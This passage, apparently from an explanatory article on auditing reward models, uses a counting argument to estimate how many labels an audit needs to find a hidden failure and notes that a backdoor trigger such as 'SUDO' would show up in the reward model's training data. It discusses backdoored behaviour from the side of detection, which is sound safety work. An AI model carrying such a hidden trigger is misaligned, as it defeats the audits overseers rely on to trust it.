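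The theorem concerns policies, and nobody seems to have proved a version for reward models, but the same counting argument applies to a simple audit. Suppose the company describes answers by ten yes/no factors, and the reward model fails at exactly one of the 1,024 combinations. If results at other combinations give no hint of where the failure is, finding it with 90% probability again takes 921 labels, even without noise. If the failure depends on only three of the factors, it covers one combination in eight, and 23 random labels would find it 95% of the time.

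The hidden-branch auditor can learn only from queries, but the company can also inspect its reward model's training data, where a trigger like "SUDO" would appear many times.
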